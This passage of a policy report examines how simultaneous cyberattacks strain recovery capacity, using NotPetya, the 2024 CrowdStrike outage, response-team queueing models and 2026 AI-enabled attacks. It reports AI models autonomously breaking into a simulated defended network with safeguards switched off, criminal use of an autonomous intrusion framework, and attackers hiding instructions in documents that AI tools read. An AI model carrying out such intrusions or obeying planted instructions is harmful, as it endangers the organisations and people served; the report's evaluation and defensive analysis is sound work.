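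Lending helps much less when the missing input is a physical product. The NotPetya malware that wiped Maersk's computers in 2017 also hurt companies it never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) compared the customers of directly hit firms with similar firms elsewhere and found that the customers' revenues and profits fell. The data covered 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018, including 233 affected customers (Macchiavelli, *Propagation of Cyberattacks through Firms' Supply Chains*).

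Losses were larger for customers who had few alternative suppliers or bought specialised inputs. Bank credit lines limited further damage by helping affected customers keep their staff and continue investing, but credit did not replace the missing goods. It also cannot supply blood tests to an undamaged hospital or crews to an airline. These organisations need a stock, a spare or a second supplier, arranged before the failure.

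There is less evidence on how an attack would affect confidence in banks. An attack that stops a bank from paying out may also prevent a run, since customers gain nothing by rushing to withdraw. But Eisenbach and colleagues point out that clients of the bank's undamaged businesses could still leave, and that rumours could prompt withdrawals from banks that were not attacked. They suggest that authorities could certify key banks as unaffected, which would work only if the authorities could quickly find out which banks those were. None of the outages in this report caused a bank run, but in most of them everybody knew within about a day which organisation had failed. If an attack quietly altered records at an unknown number of banks, people would not know which banks were affected.

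In 2026 the Bank of England is running two exercises to test how a failure at a shared supplier could spread. Both use the scenario of a worldwide disruption at a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. One is a simulation for about 40 of the most important financial firms and infrastructures. The other is a desk-based stress test, with findings due in summer 2027. Its two earlier rounds covered corrupted data in a retail payment system and a lost connection to the system that settles government bonds. Both exercises are limited to the financial sector, so they don't test how hospitals or water companies that rent from the same provider would cope.

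## Repairing many organisations at once

Most recovery plans assume that only one organisation is in trouble. Its managers call a security company hired in advance, software suppliers send engineers, a wholesaler delivers new computers, and a government agency offers advice. If a hundred organisations do this in the same week, they compete for the same people and equipment, and most have to wait.

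### What victims would compete for

The scarcest resource would probably be teams that can trace an intruder and lead the rebuilding of a network. There seems to be no official count of such teams, but Mandiant, a Google subsidiary and one of the largest response companies, reported more than 450,000 hours of investigations in 2024. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is the work of 250 people, or 50 teams of five. Clients had already paid for those hours, so the figure reflects demand in an ordinary year and doesn't show how many teams were free to take on more work.

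Many organisations pay a response company a retainer, a fee that guarantees help within a set number of hours. A company with 50 teams can sell 500 retainers and keep its promises as long as no more than one client in ten calls at once. The clients' recovery plans rely on the same teams, even though each plan looks sound on its own.

Software suppliers have more people. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers after the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, according to its *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Hardware can run short too. In 2012, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Chris Kubecka, a security adviser who helped with the recovery, said the company bought 50,000 hard drives directly from factories in Southeast Asia and paid extra to get them first, so other buyers had to wait.

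The main source of government help in the United States is CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which had about 3,732 funded positions in 2025 (Federal News Network, *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025)). Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left since President Trump took office (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026)). That leaves roughly 2,000 people, many of whom don't work on incidents. In March 2026 the agency planned to hire about 300 more. Its 2027 budget request would cut positions to 2,865, according to AFCEA, an association for military and government technology specialists. That is still more than the agency now employs, so much of the cut could come from vacant positions.

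The cuts have already reduced help for small operators. McKay (2026) reports in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment in late August, calling them redundant. James Lewis, the sceptic about cyber catastrophes, told McKay that CISA was no longer functional. CISA began a yearlong review of its services in October, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

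CISA mostly warns, advises and coordinates, and large companies hire other firms to rebuild their networks. CISA's losses therefore matter less to a big bank than to a water company with a dozen employees and no such firm on retainer.

### How long the last victim waits

Suppose attackers hit 100 organisations at once, 20 response teams are available, and each recovery takes three weeks. Three weeks is close to Coveware's average for its ransomware clients. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that have to switch to manual procedures after an attack.

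The teams can help 20 victims at a time. They finish the first 20 after three weeks, another 20 after six, and the last 20 after 15. The average victim recovers after (3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15) / 5 = 9 weeks. With N victims, c teams and s weeks per recovery, and if N is a multiple of c, the times are

$$T_{\text{last}} = \frac{sN}{c}, \qquad T_{\text{average}} = \frac{s}{2}\left(\frac{N}{c} + 1\right)$$

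| Assumption | Last victim recovers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 victims, 20 teams, 3 weeks each | 15 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 200 victims | 30 weeks | 16.5 weeks |
| 40 teams | 9 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| Each recovery takes 1.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Teams leave after 1 week, and victims' staff finish the job | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |

The speed of recovery depends as much on how long each specialist team has to stay as on the number of teams. A victim whose own staff can restore servers needs specialists only until the intruder is out. Organisations without such staff, including most small ones, need a team for longer, which delays help for those still waiting.

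Attackers can also overwhelm the teams without striking on one day. If λ new victims need help each week, the queue stays under control only while

$$\lambda s < c$$

If each recovery takes one team three weeks, 20 teams can handle 20 / 3, or about 6.7, organisations a week. If ten are hit each week, the queue grows by about 3.3 a week. After 12 weeks, 40 organisations are waiting, and the newest will not get a team for six weeks.

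Delays become serious before attacks reach the limit, because they don't arrive evenly. If attacks arrive at random and some recoveries take much longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 16 hours at five victims a week, six days at six, and more than five weeks at 6.5. Response companies make money by keeping their teams busy, but those with nearly all their teams busy are the least able to absorb a small rise in attacks.

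Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, or about four a week, up from 89 the year before. If each incident needed one team for three weeks, about 12 teams would be busy at any time. If the number of incidents doubled again, about 24 teams would be needed, and a pool of 20 would be too small.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

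The best evidence of how organisations recover when many are disrupted at once comes from an accident. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It issued a correction 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had failed by then.

The correction did not reach machines that were already crashing. Someone usually had to start each one in a restricted mode, delete a file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also had to type a long recovery key. At 15 minutes a machine, the repair would have taken 2.1 million hours of work, or nearly five years for Mandiant's investigators. The repair took days because thousands of organisations used their own technicians, who all followed the same published instructions.

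| What recovered | Time since the faulty update |
|---|---|
| 321 of 553 disrupted hospitals | Within 6 hours |
| Most large US airlines | About 3 days |
| 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors | Nearly 6 days |
| Delta Air Lines | About 6 days |
| 99% of the sensors | Nearly 11 days |

The sensor figures, from CBS News and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), are percentages of the sensors online before the update. Some of those machines never crashed, so more than 3% of the crashed machines were still waiting for repair after six days. An online sensor shows that its computer is running, but the service that computer supports may still be down.

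Delta was slow to recover because it had more to repair and a harder backlog to clear. Koenig (2024) reports in *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* that more than half of its systems ran on Windows, and that after restarting each one, staff had to get the applications working together again. Technicians got the crew-scheduling program running, but it could not process so many changes at once. Flights that weekend were more than 90% full, so rebooking the passengers of one cancelled flight took the empty seats on about nine others.

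On the Monday after the CrowdStrike outage, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200 (Fortune (2024)). Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated the cost at roughly $550 million, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, cancelled relatively few.

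More outside engineers might not have helped Delta much. Microsoft's lawyer later wrote that Delta had declined free help and that its crew program did not run on Microsoft's technology. Delta's lawyer complained that CrowdStrike's offer of help had come too late. Southwest had a similar problem in December 2022, when its crew-scheduling system failed to keep up after a winter storm and the airline cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in 15 days.

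Hospitals generally recovered faster. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, repeatedly scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruption at 759. Scans of network addresses detected the outage at 553 of these, and 43 of the 553 took more than 48 hours to recover. The paper sometimes describes these as counts of services, but its percentages are correct only if they are counts of hospitals. The affected systems included patient records, medical images and fetal monitors. The scans could show only whether a system responded over the internet, so some hospitals may still have had many computers out of action on the wards after their outside connections returned.

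CrowdStrike's failure was unusually easy to repair for its size. Every victim had the same fault, CrowdStrike knew what it was and published the remedy, and the data were intact. Victims did not have to look for an intruder, so almost none needed a specialist team. In the scans of hospitals' record systems, 299 hospitals belonged to 52 organisations, so the 759 disrupted hospitals probably belonged to about 130. If an attacker had broken into all 130 organisations and each had needed a team for three weeks, 50 teams with no other clients would have taken nine weeks to finish.

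At a hearing that September, Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked people to imagine what a skilled state could do if a routine update caused this much disruption. The comparison is fair for how widely damage can spread but less useful for repair times, because an attacker would not publish the remedy within 78 minutes. Criminals exploited the confusion by sending fraudulent emails, which staff had to deal with while restarting machines.

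The simplest protection is to limit how many machines a failure can reach. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, pointed out that another security company had begun releasing updates in stages after a similar failure in 2007. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited before sending it to the rest, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

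### Testing several firms together

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has asked financial firms and authorities to reconsider whether their "deep cyber recovery capabilities" and coordination arrangements are still sufficient. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) does not answer that question. In the worst of its three scenarios, AI strengthens attackers faster than firms can adapt, attackers exploit the same weakness at several firms, and suppliers may be unable to support every affected client at once.

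The committee is considering whether the most important systems need stronger recovery options. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which engineers reinstall everything on empty machines in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service. Such a facility would shorten the queue for response teams, because a bank that can run its core payments on one has less need of a team in the first week. The committee also asks whether the industry should organise more of its response jointly, since each firm now prepares largely on its own.

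The Bank also expects its tests to pay more attention to "simultaneous multi-firm disruption". UK Finance (2026) names CBEST and STAR-FS as red-team programmes that could include AI scenarios. If testers attack ten firms one after another, each firm can rely on the same response company and pass. The Bank's two exercises on a failed cloud provider involve many firms, but they are not designed to test whether there are enough people to repair the firms themselves.

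A regulator could test this directly at little cost. It could ask 40 firms on the same morning whom they would call for help, then ask each company they named how many of its callers it could serve that week. Firms might not want competitors to know who their suppliers are, but the regulator would not have to publish the names.

### Who decides who is helped first

The order in which teams help victims can matter more than the average wait. Suppose 20 of the 100 victims are hospitals. If teams work in random order, the hospitals take 9 weeks to recover on average. If teams help the hospitals first, that average falls to 3 weeks, while the average for the other 80 victims rises from 9 weeks to 10.5.

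The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan dates from 2016. CISA published a draft update in December 2024, and Matthews described that draft in November 2026. Under the draft, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal response, the FBI would lead the investigation, and CISA would give victims technical help. But CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis, according to CSIS. Private companies own most critical infrastructure and mostly don't have to cooperate, although regulations, contracts and emergency powers create some exceptions.

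In Britain, the NCSC grades incidents from category 6 to category 1. In a category 1 emergency, ministers lead the response through COBR, the government's crisis committee, while the NCSC coordinates departments and works with the police. The Bank, the Treasury and the FCA have their own arrangements for the financial sector. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers give regulated organisations instructions on national security grounds.

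Neither system gives anyone a clear, tested power to move a private response team from a retailer to a hospital. Contracts would therefore decide much of the order in which victims get help, and those with the best retainers would go first. These are often large companies, which can also do more of the recovery work themselves. Governments could change this at little cost by agreeing with response companies in advance on which clients may have to wait.

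### Could help come from elsewhere?

Electricity companies show that sharing repair crews can work. After Hurricane Ida, crews came to Louisiana from other states, because a storm hits one region and leaves others with workers to spare. But a flaw in widely used software may hit both the organisation that needs help and the one that would have sent it. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update meant that airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries needed their own technicians on the same day.

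The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve, created under a 2025 law, pays private response companies to be ready to help member states, with a budget of €36 million over three years. If a specialist costs €1,500 a day, a team of five costs about €112,500 for three weeks (15 working days), so €12 million a year would pay for roughly 100 recoveries, or two a week. However, these companies also have private clients. Unless they hire more people, the reserve changes which victims get help first but not how many can be helped at once.

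These arrangements also need officials to run them. According to MeriTalk, CISA's 2027 budget request would close the offices that manage its councils with industry and its international engagement. CISA says the closures would focus its resources on its role as national coordinator.

Sharing technicians between sectors works best for ordinary office computers. A bank's technician can restore a hospital's laptops but probably shouldn't reprogram a water plant's controllers. When the city of St. Paul shut down its systems in 2025, Minnesota's governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists. A state could do this for a few cities at once, but not for a hundred.

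AI could expand capacity by shortening the time each recovery takes. If it halved that time, the 20 teams could handle about 13 new victims a week instead of 6.7, and the last of 100 victims would recover after seven and a half weeks. AI would not speed up hard drive deliveries from factories or persuade partners to reconnect sooner. If it also helped attackers hit 200 organisations instead of 100, the last victim would again wait 15 weeks.

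## What AI changes for attackers and for repair

Researchers have measured how quickly AI models can break into a computer network, but hardly anyone has measured how much time AI saves in rebuilding one. Forecasts about AI-enabled attacks are therefore better supported than forecasts about AI-assisted repair.

### Tests against defended networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it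 in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168.

The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of a security team probably matters most, because five hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and cut it off. The safeguards matter less against attackers who run open models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 the best open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in AISI tests, and the gap had since narrowed.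 With a gap of 6 to 10 months, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027.

The tests provide little evidence about attacks on power or water controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, the kind that runs a company's office systems. Breaking into such a network can be a step towards reaching the controls. In Ukraine in 2015, intruders spent months inside the power companies' networks before opening a breaker. AI might shorten that stage, but the tests don't show whether a model could then operate unfamiliar equipment, disable its protection or hide false readings from the staff.

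The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey (2026) gave three reasons in a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee why attackers could not yet make full use of the best models. The models struggled to work reliably and unnoticed in demanding real-world conditions, they could be costly to run at scale, and only trusted partners had access to the most powerful ones. He warned that these limits might not last.

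Cost is already less of an obstacle for attackers. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimated in July that a complete attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. By December, one of the strongest models was doing the same work for about what the cheapest had cost in July. Attackers still seem to find it difficult to work unnoticed, judging by the attacks that victims have reported.

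### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs intended for red teams that let an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step with little supervision. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found the programs faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers without them, but also easy to detect.

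The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is reassuring about well-run organisations, but much less so about the water utilities whose controllers still used the manufacturer's default password. The NCSC can only judge attacks that somebody noticed, so quiet ones are probably missing from its account.

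The NCSC gave no count, but earlier in the year Britain was still having about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least about eight times the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure counts all unauthorised access. It may also overstate the number of attacks, since one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

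The clearest evidence concerns Artex, a free framework that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. Some intruders gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies kept circulating.

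On December 5 the FBI widened its warning to AI-driven attacks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, reports that campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, had begun by October. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there were, and people were still choosing the targets.

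| Case in 2026 | Role of AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial firms | Known, Artex | Theft of data on about 67,000 people |
| Customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service | Known, Artex | Access to more than 2,250 client accounts |
| European Commission, October | Reported, Artex | Breach |
| Japanese organisations, October | Suspected in many cases | Breaches |
| US water utilities, July | Possible, not established | Hours of lost supply in some towns |
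| Microsoft 365, US flights and US banks, November | No evidence | Outages of hours to a day |

The FBI published its first warning during the November outages, but officials had not connected any of them to Artex (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*). The attacks in which Artex had a known role led to stolen data or unauthorised access, and none has a published restoration time. There is therefore still no measurement of how long a service takes to recover from a disruption that AI largely carried out.

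The ConnectWise attack is the most worrying of these for recovery because its victims were customers of a backup service. An intruder who reaches backups can damage them, as happened at LA Metro.

### One flaw and many victims

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF argue that the main danger to finance comes from the scale of attacks, not from new kinds of attack. Banks, clearing houses and payment systems use many of the same operating systems, cloud services and free software components. If an attacker finds a flaw in one of these, every institution that uses it is exposed until it installs a fix. Attackers used to need time and skilled people for each target, which limited how many they could hit before the fixes arrived, but AI removes much of that limit.

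A simple model shows the effect. Suppose N institutions run the same flawed program and install the fix at an even pace over D days. Meanwhile, attackers break into r institutions a day from among those they have not yet hit and that have not yet installed the fix. The number of victims is then

$$V = rD\left(1 - e^{-N/(rD)}\right)$$

The table gives V for 500 institutions. All the inputs are assumptions.

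| Break-ins per day | Victims if fixing takes 20 days | Victims if fixing takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 184 | 99 |
| 50 | 393 | 316 |

At ten break-ins a day, halving the time to install the fix nearly halves the number of victims. At 50 a day, it reduces the number by only a fifth, because the attackers reach most institutions in the first few days. Ten a day is not an extreme assumption, since two copies of a program running day and night could carry out 16 a day if every intrusion took three hours, like the faster ones in the FBI's account. Even 99 victims would keep the 20 response teams in the last section's example busy for months.

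Attackers already reach many victims at once through shared suppliers. Besides the ConnectWise case, Stanton describes how hackers used a flaw at Optimizely, a company whose software adjusts websites, to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations in November. Nobody has reported that they used AI.

The argument is weaker for systems that few organizations use. Adrian and colleagues accept that AI may be less effective against custom-built software, although the small suppliers that write it are often slow to fix it. Differences in equipment between sites, as in the power grid, give similar protection. But one type of device played a key role in the water attacks of July 2026, so utilities also share weaknesses.

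### Where AI speeds up a recovery and where it doesn't

Adrian and colleagues list ways in which AI can help after an attack, such as sorting alerts, isolating infected systems and deciding what to restore first. They don't estimate how much time this saves, so most of the judgements in the table are inferences from the earlier cases.

| Step | AI used by the victim | AI used by the attacker | Basis |
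|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spots unusual activity sooner | Leaves less time to react, but makes more noise | Attack speed measured, benefit inferred |
| Contain | Isolates machines in seconds | Reaches more machines first | Attack speed measured, benefit inferred |
| Rebuild | Speeds up planning and reinstalling, not copying data | Damages more machines and backups | Inference |
| Verify | Does a quick first check | Leaves more accounts and changes to check | Inference |
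| Reconnect | Saves little or no time | Creates more victims that need outside assurance | Inference |
| Replace equipment | Saves little or no time | May help to damage more of it | Waiting times measured, rest inferred |

Detection should improve most, at least while AI attackers remain noisy, but their speed offsets part of the benefit. CrowdStrike found that attackers take an average of 29 minutes to move from one computer to others, which leaves no time to call in a specialist from home. The NCSC also warns that developers of future frameworks may prioritize stealth.

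For the same reason, the FBI advises organisations to let software revoke stolen passwords and isolate machines automatically, and to have people review the decision afterwards. This can turn a three-week recovery into a short interruption, but it can also cause an outage when nobody has attacked. A false alarm that isolates one office laptop is a nuisance, but one that isolates a hospital's laboratory system could delay urgent blood tests. Operators of such systems need to decide in advance which machines the software may isolate without human approval.

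AI can speed up parts of rebuilding, such as working out which systems depend on which and writing the scripts that reinstall them. South Korean officials spent much of the autumn of 2025 on this kind of work after the Daejeon fire. But AI can't move data over a network faster than the line allows, or find a clean backup if the attacker has deleted them all.

Checking is harder to hand over to AI. In the LA Metro example, if AI cut the time to check each server from four hours to one, the four-week job would take one week. But staff would have to trust the result, and the intruder may have tampered with the evidence. The FBI warns that attackers can mislead AI tools by hiding instructions in the emails and other documents they read. It advises against letting any tool that reads outside material change records or settings without a person's approval. A recovery team that follows this advice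 can make such changes only as fast as its staff can approve them.

An attacker can also tolerate mistakes better than a defender can. If an AI agent fails to break in nine times and succeeds on the tenth, the attacker has lost only some time and computing power. If a defender's agent wrongly declares one server in ten clean, the intruder can return. The NCSC draws the same distinction in *One does not simply defend agentically*, saying that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can, though they can still do much with it.

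The steps that AI does not speed up set a minimum recovery time. Suppose a victim needs 21 days to recover: eight to investigate the break-in and check the systems, three to reinstall software, four to copy the data back, and six to reconcile records with partners and reconnect. If AI made the investigating, checking and reinstalling four times as fast, those 11 days would shrink to less than three, and the recovery would take about 13 days. Even if AI did that work instantly, the recovery would still take ten days.

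AI makes almost no difference to repair time where equipment has burned out. A utility that waits 128 weeks for a transformer would save little time by planning the installation a week faster.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that suppliers can fix before an attack, which can avoid the need for recovery. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Bailey. Some of these will turn out to be harmless or not real flaws.

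Far fewer flaws have been fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list in November. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the list, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Much open-source software depends on a few volunteers, who have to confirm each report, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else.

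Large suppliers are keeping up better. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes in the Firefox web browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had in any full year before 2026. The Linux kernel project maintains the core of an operating system that most servers use. It fixed over 1,000 flaws in a month, according to a speech by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, previewed in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

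The number of published flaws is also growing quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new critical flaws a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025 and almost 20 a day from April to mid-May 2026. They caution that the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws of all kinds in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers use only about 1.4% of published flaws. At that rate, they would use about 1,400 of the 100,000, or a little over four a day. Operators have to guess which ones those are, so they can't simply install those fixes at once and test the others properly.

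A supplier's fix protects nobody until the operator installs it. Alpena Township still had its old modems a month after the July attack. An organisation like that gains nothing when suppliers produce fixes faster, and it may be worse off, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

Installing fixes in a hurry can interrupt a service. Bailey wrote that even if no attacker exploited the new flaws, firms would have to install and test changes so much faster that errors and outages would become more likely. His colleague Sam Woods had already called patching the main driver of outages. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 and the Microsoft failure of November 2026 both began with an update.

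If one update in 500 causes a two-hour outage, and AI raises the number of updates a bank installs from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, the bank can expect two more outages, or four more hours of downtime. The extra updates still reduce its expected downtime overall if they cut the yearly chance of a three-week outage by more than 0.8 percentage points. For a single bank, fixing quickly is usually the better choice, even with some errors. The danger is greater when thousands of organisations install the same faulty update on the same morning. Releasing updates in stages limits that damage but leaves the last organisations to receive them exposed for longer.

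### Do defenders gain more?

Defenders may benefit more from AI than attackers, partly because they have better access to code and models. A software company can run a model on its own source code, which an attacker often can't see, and AI companies have given selected defenders their strongest models before the public. Also, once a supplier has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the repair, attackers can no longer use it, so a program's stock of old flaws should shrink. Bailey wrote in July that the restricted models seemed to have been used mainly to find and repair flaws. As of November 3, British officials had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in discovered flaws.

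Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, but these exploited familiar weaknesses. This supports the defenders' case in one respect, because the many newly discovered flaws do not seem to have caused the autumn attacks. The victims had failed to deal with known weaknesses, which also suggests that finding flaws was not the main problem.

Aldasoro and colleagues doubt that AI helps attackers and defenders equally. An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect every system all the time. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance of at least one way in is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Removing half of the flaws lowers it only to 39%, while removing nine tenths lowers it to about 10%. AI therefore helps a defender much more if it makes the clean-up nearly complete than if the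 work stops halfway.

The BIS economists also think banks will tend to search too little for flaws in shared software, because the bank that finds a flaw pays for the search while every other user benefits. That is a good reason for regulators to organise the searching jointly. The economists are less sure why shares in security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, since a more dangerous world should increase demand for their products. Investors may have thought that AI would make those products obsolete, or that customers could now defend themselves.

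The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. After the Zero Energy result, the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It also expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

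Both sides may be right about different organisations. A browser maker with hundreds of engineers and early access to the best models probably gains more from AI than its attackers do. A town with two public works employees does not, because it lacks the people to install fixes for the flaws AI finds. Most of the services with the least to fall back on, such as small water systems, clinics and local hospitals, are more like the town. The cost of attacking them has already fallen to about $50, while a new modem, a spare server or a second technician costs as much as before.
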